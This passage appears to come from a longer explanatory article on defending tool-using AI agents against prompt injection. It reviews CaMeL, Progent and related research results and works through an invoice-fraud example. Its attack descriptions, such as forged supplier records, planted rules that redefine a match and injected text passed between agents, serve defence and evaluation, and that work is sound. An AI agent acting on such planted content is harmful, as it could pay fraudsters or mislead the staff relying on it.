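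Even a trusted source can supply the wrong value. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". If the company directory is out of date, the agent may find an address there that the user never authorised, and a check on sources alone would accept it. The paper's system also compares the input with what the user authorised, and its stricter versions refuse the call if they cannot confirm both the source and the authorisation. The invoice agent would therefore need to check that the account is on file for Harrow Print, not just for some approved supplier.

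### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design, which works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program for the task.
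2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as the amount on an invoice, a separate "quarantined" model extracts it. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter stores the extracted value without showing it to the planning model, and keeps a record of its provenance.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the provenance of the inputs against a security policy.

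*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable, so it can't give the planning model instructions. This protection requires removing the central feature of a ReAct agent, which is generating a new thought after each tool result to choose the next action.

For an invoice, the program could read the email, look up the supplier record, compare the two account numbers, and either pay or ask the finance team. A note that redefines what counts as a match would never reach the planning model. A forged supplier lookup wouldn't stop the program from making the real one. But this protection requires the program to compare the numbers in code. If it instead asks the quarantined model whether the accounts match, the false rule in the note can change that model's answer.

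Untrusted data can also decide which branch of the program runs, which is necessary for the agent to treat good and bad invoices differently. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this in a similar design. A planted comment makes the quarantined model give the wrong answer to a simple question, such as whether a software issue is critical. The agent then works on the wrong issue, even though the answer has the right format and the plan is unchanged.

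Choi and colleagues also tested their forged records against designs of this kind. A defence that only made the agent plan in advance reduced attack success from 49.1% to 40.7%. CaMeL without security policies reduced it to 25.0%, but some attacks still worked because the forged records led the quarantined model to extract false values. Adding the normal policies reduced it only slightly further, to 23.1%. They traced this small improvement to a bug that lost track of where values came from.

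CaMeL's strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value decides whether the program reaches a later step. It stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. An invoice agent in this mode might have to refer every payment to a person for approval, because the decision to pay always depends partly on the email.

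Progent let through 22.2% of the same attacks and completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks. It completed a far smaller share in Wang and colleagues' tests, where the right action depended on what the agent read. How much its written policies reduce task completion therefore varies greatly with the type of task.

*SPIDES* (2026) reports a similar weakness in browser agents. With one of the defences it tested, false-data attacks still succeeded 43.3–63.3% of the time, depending on the model, though there were only six such scenarios.

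### The latest costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, in which a lead agent delegates multi-step professional tasks to specialist agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write code to process each tool's output before seeing any output, and stronger models seem to do this better. The researchers also had to add a description of every tool's output format.

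On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, CaMeL cut average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show any benefit for that model. The tests used no security policies, so the results mainly concern planted instructions rather than false values.

The few attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. In one example, a lead agent put text from a poisoned website into its instructions to a messaging agent, which treated the attacker's words as its user's request. Sending such text through a separate data channel stopped these attacks. On AssetOpsBench, this change lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average.

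Chang and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion much more on cases they generated themselves. It cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, an input filter, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All of these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

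Small models may be unable to use CaMeL. *CapLite* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B made 30 model calls under CaMeL without running any tools.

### Three checks on the same invoice

Suppose the company tries three ways of approving Harrow Print's invoices. The first approves an invoice if the agent states at least 90% confidence, the threshold from the earlier gate calculation. The second uses a score from another model that reads the same context. The third uses code to check that the account is on file for Harrow Print and that the amount matches an approved order. Nobody has run this comparison, so the entries below are predictions based on how the checks work.

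| Attack | Agent's own confidence | Outside score | Record check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false rule or forged lookup makes the fraudster's account look right | Misses it if the agent is sure | Probably misses it | Stops it |
| The email persuades the agent to pay the same invoice twice | Misses it if the agent is sure | May stop it, since the context shows the first payment | Misses it unless the record marks the order as paid |
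| Harrow Print bills for an approved order it never delivered | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless the record covers deliveries |
| The fraudster got the supplier record changed beforehand | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A false warning stops an honest payment | Holds the payment, as the attacker wants | Has no payment to score | Has no payment to check |

The record check is the only check that reliably stops the main fraud, but it covers only the facts in the record. For example, the agent is supposed to read emails, including one claiming that the goods have arrived. If the company has no delivery record, that claim can determine whether the agent pays, even though the account, the amount and the plan are all correct.

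A false warning needs a different remedy, because all three checks act only on payments the agent proposes. Xiao's instructions to verify a warning before obeying it would help by sending the agent to the official record.

The fourth attack is the hardest to rule out, because suppliers do change banks and somebody has to update the record. The fraudster may not need the agent to pay. *CapLite* includes a case in which planted text affected the agent's final answer even though the agent changed nothing. The invoice agent could likewise refuse a payment but tell the employee that Harrow Print has a new account. If the employee then updates the record, the next invoice will pass the check. The company therefore needs to confirm the change through a channel the email's sender can't control, for example by calling the phone number it already had on file.
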